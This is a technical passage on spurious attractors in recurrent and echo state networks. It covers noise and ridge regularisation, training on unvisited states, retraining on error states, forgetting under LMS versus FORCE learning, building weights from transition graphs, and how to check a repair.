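Noise makes the regression fit states around the trajectory as well as on it. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to n recorded states has the same average effect as a ridge penalty with λ² = nσ². For σ = 10⁻⁴ and n = 50,000, λ² is only 0.0005. Ceni and colleagues used noise of this size but added it inside the tanh function while the network ran. The noise therefore also spread through the reservoir, so the equivalence is only approximate. Their training still produced the faulty network, which shows that noise this weak does not reliably prevent spurious attractors.

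Adding noise to the feedback during training acts more directly on the output loop. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the feedback is 0.7 or 1.3 when the target is 1, and −0.7 or −1.3 when the target is −1. The weights that fit these data are a = −0.007 and b = 1.006. If a disturbance then lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, the next output is 1.00. It would be 0.92 with the weights that a small ridge penalty selects, and 0.75 with the pair that makes 0 stable. The noise-trained weights have a larger sum of squares than the ridge weights (1.01 against 0.63), so feedback noise and a ridge penalty are not interchangeable here.

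A related method, Jacobian regularisation, penalises how strongly the next state or output responds to a small disturbance. In this example, it penalises the slope of G at 1 and −1. For weak noise, the two methods are nearly equivalent, because a small disturbance causes an error of roughly the disturbance times the slope.

Both methods mainly control the dynamics near the recorded states. Adding a third neuron with feedback weight 2, and using output weights of about −0.81 for tanh(z), 2.40 for tanh(2z) and −0.70 for tanh(5z), gives the correct output at 1 with a slope of zero. If a disturbance moves the output to 0.7, the next output is 0.94. The network looks robust by either measure, but an output of 0 is also stable. A ridge penalty would discourage this solution because its squared output weights sum to 6.9, which is a reason to combine noise with regularisation.

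Strong noise can make the target ambiguous. If the feedback errors are as large as 1, a feedback value of 0 can occur when the target is 1 and when it is −1, and the regression fits an output between the two. The noise should therefore stay well below half the distance between the permitted outputs. Testing whether noise reduces the number of spurious attractors requires training networks with and without it from the same random weights, then searching each network for attractors. A better output under noise would not show that there are fewer spurious attractors, because wider basins around the task attractors could improve the output even if a distant spurious attractor remained.

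### Training on states that ordinary runs never visit

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) deals with a similar gap in the training data of recurrent language models, which can fail on texts longer than those they trained on. Its "unexplored states hypothesis" is that they fail when training covers only some of the states they can reach.

The paper tests four interventions on Mamba-2 models, each of which changes the starting state of training sequences. The two that worked best were State Passing, which draws starting states from those the model can actually reach, and truncated backpropagation through time, which splits a long sequence into pieces and carries the state from one piece to the next. With either method, all the models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens after 100 additional training steps. For a model with 130 million parameters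 and a training length of 2,048 tokens, State Passing also kept the spread of the internal states nearly constant beyond that length.

These experiments measured the spread of the states and perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next token worse, but they did not count attractors. Mamba-2's state-space layers also update their state linearly, so they cannot have several separate stable points under a constant input. The results therefore support training on a wider range of states, but are not evidence that it removes spurious attractors.

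The idea can also be applied to a flip-flop network that learns by gradient descent. One starts some training runs from random states, or from the spurious attractors of an earlier version of the network, and counts errors only after both channels have received a pulse, because no output is correct or incorrect before then. If the network stays at a spurious attractor after those pulses, the loss now includes the error. Training takes longer, and random states still cover only a tiny part of a 500-dimensional space.

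In an echo state network, varying the reservoir's starting state during training does little to prevent spurious attractors, since the effect of that state fades while the feedback line carries the correct output. If a difference between two reservoir states shrinks by 10% per step, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. Training has to vary the feedback values instead, because a wrong output can persist only through the feedback loop.

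Longer training sequences help with rare inputs, but inefficiently. A random recording of 50,000 steps has a 45% chance of missing any given series of three pulses on consecutive steps. Adding such series to the training data directly takes far fewer steps than waiting for them to occur by chance. Longer gaps between pulses help in gradient training because they expose slow drift that short gaps would hide.

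### Retraining on the input that caused the error

After a spurious attractor has caused an error in an echo state network, one should record the network's states while it runs on its own output, then train on those states paired with the correct targets. Replaying the inputs that led to the error with the correct output on the feedback line would add little, because the correct feedback keeps the state away from the spurious attractor.

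The ridge formula shows how much this changes the output. Let p be the state at the spurious attractor, and let

h = pᵀ(XᵀX + λ²I)⁻¹p

Adding m copies of p with the correct target divides the output error at p by 1 + mh. If h were 0.001, 9,000 copies would reduce the central study's error of 0.60 in the second output to 0.06. That many copies would equal 18% of the length of the original recording and could noticeably reduce accuracy elsewhere. If the recording hardly covered the direction of p and h were 1, nine copies would be enough for the same reduction.

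When the output at p is close to (−1, −1), the feedback returns nearly those values to the reservoir, which then moves towards its state for (−1, −1), so p is no longer fixed. But the attractor may have shifted to a nearby state instead of vanishing, so one has to search around p again. If the output at the shifted attractor is now, for example, (−0.97, −0.95), and the network responds correctly to later pulses from there, the attractor is still present but harmless. The new training data should also include the states between the pulse and p, because the outcome depends on where the pulse takes the network.

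In a tanh network without bias terms, this repair also applies to the mirror-image state −p. Reversing the sign of both a state and its target leaves the squared error unchanged, so adding p with the target (−1, −1) has the same effect as adding −p with the target (1, 1).

### Trial order and forgetting

Ridge regression uses all recorded steps at once, so the order of the rows does not affect the result. Order matters when a network learns one trial after another, because a later trial can destroy an attractor that an earlier one created.

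In *One step back, two steps forward*, Beer and Barak (2019) studied this within individual tasks. They used networks of 500 neurons with random internal weights and output feedback, and trained only the output weights. In one task, the network received a value between 1 and 5 for half a second and had to hold it for up to six seconds. In another, it received a frequency for two cycles and had to produce the matching sine and cosine waves for ten more.

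The study compared two learning rules, least mean squares (LMS) and FORCE. LMS is gradient descent on the current error. FORCE also estimates P, the inverse of the correlation matrix of the network's past activity, and multiplies each update by it. P is small in directions that the activity has often taken, so new trials hardly change the weights in those directions.

After 300 memory trials, the FORCE network performed almost perfectly. The LMS network always drifted to the last value it had trained on, and another 10,000 trials did not help. For each value, Beer and Barak calculated the state the network would take if it received the correct feedback, then measured the difference between its output in that state and the correct output. With FORCE the difference was close to zero across the whole range, so the network had an approximate line of fixed points. With LMS it was zero only near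 4.2, and each trial created a new attractor that the next trial destroyed.

When Beer and Barak reset P after every trial, FORCE behaved like LMS, which confirms that the record of past activity prevents the forgetting. When P contained the first trial's fixed point but not the path leading to it, both fixed points existed after the second trial, but the first was unstable. Protecting a fixed point therefore required data from the states around it as well as from the point itself.

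Interference was strongest when successive trials produced similar activity. In a simplified case with two target states of length 1 and dot product c, where each LMS trial runs until its own error is zero, every trial multiplies the distance from the common solution by c, so convergence is slower when the states are more similar. Reducing the distance to 1% takes 11 rounds of two trials at c = 0.8 and 229 rounds at c = 0.99. In the actual networks, the number of trials LMS needed grew exponentially as Beer and Barak increased the number of target values from one to five, while FORCE needed a single trial per value.

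To test the effect of order, they trained networks on nine memory values or ten frequencies, presented either in random order or up and down the scale, and ran each condition ten times. With LMS, the error fell much faster in random order, although it remained high after many trials. With FORCE, order made much less difference. An order chosen to minimise the similarity between successive trials was about as good as a random one, so ordinary shuffling is probably enough.

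Beer and Barak measured only the output error when they compared orders. In the interference experiments, they looked for attractors only at the states where they expected them, so they would have missed a spurious attractor elsewhere. Their results concern the loss of required attractors, and matter for repairs because retraining a network only on the sequence that caused an error is the kind of sequential learning in which LMS caused forgetting. Mixing the new data with the old avoids this but requires storing the old data. FORCE avoids it by storing P, which has 250,000 entries for 500 neurons.

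### Choosing the weights from a graph

Instead of training a network and then looking for faults, one can choose weights that produce a given graph of states and switches. Ashwin and Postlethwaite proved that this is possible for a large class of graphs, using one neuron per state and only four different weight values. The graph must meet three conditions:

- No state has an arrow to itself.
- No two states have arrows in both directions between them.
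- No state has arrows to two others that are themselves connected by an arrow.

Their networks run in continuous time, and each neuron's value moves towards its summed input. One neuron is active in each planned state. To let a push of 0.2 trigger a switch, their formulas give a weight of 1 from each neuron to itself, 0.4 along each arrow, −0.6 against each arrow and 0 between all other pairs. The activation function is 0 below 0.45, rises linearly from 0 to 1 between 0.45 and 0.55, and is 1 above 0.55.

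The active neuron then keeps the summed input of each possible successor at 0.4, just below the rising part of the function. An additional input of 0.2 raises one successor to 0.6, which makes it fully active. The successor's weight of −0.6 to the old neuron lowers that neuron's summed input from 1 to 0.4, and the old neuron switches off.

In this proof, the activation function has to become steeper as the required push gets smaller. Fadera and Ashwin avoid this by using one smooth function that is 0 below 0.25 and 1 above 0.75, and adjusting only the weights. A smaller push can trigger a switch as the weight along its arrow approaches the fold, the value at which the old state would vanish. Setting this weight δ²/4 below the fold value is enough to allow switches with a push of δ. Each arrow can have its own threshold, and the design still works despite small errors in the weights.

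The two-bit flip-flop violates the second condition, because a pulse can change (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and another can change it back. Fadera and Ashwin handle two-way arrows by adding helper neurons that become active only during a switch. With two helpers for each of the four two-way connections, the flip-flop needs 12 neurons. In general, a graph with N states and no arrows from a state to itself needs at most N² neurons. For ten bits, the hand-built design with a separate pair of neurons for each bit uses 20 neurons, compared with 11,264 for Fadera and Ashwin's construction.

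Ashwin and Postlethwaite only conjectured that their networks could be made almost complete, meaning a random push of limited size has zero probability of leading outside the planned graph. Fadera and Ashwin's proof covers graphs that meet all three conditions, but not their extension to two-way arrows.

Even an almost complete network can have spurious attractors. Fadera and Ashwin note that states with two active neurons are generally stable in their construction, and Ashwin and Postlethwaite note that a large push can take their network to a stable state at the origin. An almost complete network is guaranteed not to reach such states after a small push, but the states still exist.

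The theorems prove that networks without spurious transitions exist, but not that training finds them. The construction calculates the weights from the complete graph, whereas training uses examples to reduce the output error, which contains no term for unplanned attractors. Fadera and Ashwin report training a constructed two-state network to learn the transitions of an echo state network that solved a one-bit flip-flop. They caution against imposing a fixed graph in general, because the trained network may be able to reach attractors that the graph leaves out. Ashwin and Postlethwaite suggest training with weights close to their four values, but did not test this.

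### Checking a repair

Any repair that changes the recurrent dynamics can affect states other than the one it targets. If an attractor disappears, another basin may grow to include states from the lost one, and a required switch may then need a stronger or more precise pulse. One should therefore run the same tests before and after the repair, with the same inputs, noise and tolerances.

1. Repeat the attractor search from the old starting states. Also start the repaired network at each of the old attractors and see where it settles.
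2. Apply every pulse from every attractor, including pulses that arrive before the network has settled. Compare the margins as well as the destinations, because a switch that still works may now land close to a border.
3. Run the task on new sequences as well as on the one that caused the error. Otherwise, the test only shows that the network has learned that sequence.

The task test should also measure how long the output takes to switch. The one-bit memory with b = 0.6 has no spurious attractors but misses single pulses. Raising its input weight from 6 to 12 lets a single pulse switch the output again, but the output then takes 12 steps to pass −0.9, counting the step with the pulse. The average gap between pulses in the flip-flop simulations is only ten steps, so another pulse will often arrive before the switch is complete. Counting attractors and testing single pulses from rest would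 not reveal this problem.

Which of the listed checks a repair has to pass depends on its aim. A new read-out outside the feedback loop leaves the attractors unchanged, so only its outputs need checking. If the repair was meant to make an attractor unreachable, the search will still find it, and the repair should be judged by whether any input drives the network to the attractor and how close the nearest input brings it.

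Testing a training method requires more than one repaired network, because retraining with different random weights might have removed the spurious attractor anyway. Suppose 10% of networks trained in the ordinary way have a spurious attractor. If a new method has no effect, there is still a 35% chance that ten networks trained with it will all be free of spurious attractors. This chance falls below 5% only with 29 or more networks.
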